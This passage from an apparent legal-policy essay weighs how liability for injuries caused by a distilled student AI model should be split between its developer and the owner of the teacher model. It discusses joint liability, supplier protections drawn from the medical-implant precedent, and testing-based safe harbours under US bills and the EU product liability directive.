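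Heron's owner probably has more money than its licensees. It may also be able to prevent more harm at lower cost, because correcting one mistake in Heron could protect the users of 50 students. If the owner were liable for everything Heron's students did, it would choose licensees more carefully. But it would also pay for mistakes licensees made in training that it never saw. It could respond by licensing only to large companies, or by demanding control over every update.

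Making the teacher model's owner fully liable would also give labs a reason not to sanction distillation. An owner that licensed its model for distillation would face claims over harm caused by the student models, while one that ignored covert distillation probably wouldn't. If labs leave distillation unsanctioned, they can't require any safety tests of the students.

If both companies are liable, the father has the best chance of being paid and doesn't have to prove where the mistake began. But the richer company may pay for the poorer one's mistake. Heron's owner could reasonably object that a court would be treating it as Wren's insurer.

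The fairest arrangement would make the developer liable for any defect in the student, and make the teacher's owner jointly liable only for faults in what it supplied or information it withheld. Compulsory insurance for the developer would cover most of the remaining risk that it goes bankrupt and can't pay. The EU directive comes fairly close to this arrangement if courts treat a teacher's output as a component. If they don't, the owner escapes strict liability even when the teacher's answers caused the injury.

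### Whether liability would stop licensing

Suppose Heron's owner would earn €5 million from a licence but estimates a 2% chance of €400 million in claims. The expected cost is €8 million, so the owner refuses to sell. If the owner were liable only for its own faults, and these made up a quarter of the risk, the expected cost would fall to €2 million and the licence would be worth selling.

Something similar happened with medical implants. DuPont supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant made by Vitek. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but spent tens of millions of dollars on them and stopped supplying material for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law that lets such suppliers leave a lawsuit early, unless they made or sold the implant or their material didn't meet the agreed specifications.

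A similar rule would suit a teacher's owner, which could leave the case early if it had supplied the agreed version of the model, disclosed the faults it knew about and handed over its logs. The law should also state that helping to test a student doesn't count as participating in its design, so that owners aren't penalized for giving safety advice.

### Safe harbours for tested students

A safe harbour would protect a student's developer from some claims if the developer met stated conditions. Politicians have proposed safe harbours for AI in general. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let approved private organisations certify models and given the developers of certified models some protection in court. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided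 the developers publish model cards and design specifications.

Such a law might encourage testing by rewarding developers for passing, and insurers would know what to check. But a developer might train for the required test and ignore everything else. Full immunity would also leave the father to pay for his own injury, and no existing test is good enough to justify that.

In 1996 the US Supreme Court held that companies could still be sued over the design of medical devices that regulators had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older device, because that review mainly concerned equivalence, not safety. In 2008 it blocked most such suits over devices that had passed a full safety review. Likewise, only a student model's own test results should count toward protection from liability, not its resemblance to its teacher.

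Under a modest safe harbour, a court could presume that the developer had been careful if an independent tester had passed the exact version in use and the developer had kept complete records, reported incidents and carried insurance. The injured person could rebut the presumption, and the insurer would still pay for injuries caused by a defect. The protection would end if the developer learned of a serious fault and failed to act.

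EU countries couldn't offer immunity from the directive on their own, because national law may not reduce a manufacturer's liability under it. They could reward testing in other ways, such as giving tested student models preference in public purchasing. In either system, the protection should cover only the configuration the tester examined. If the tester had examined Wren without the phone maker's instruction to leave out disclaimers, the phone maker couldn't use that result as a defence against the father's claim.
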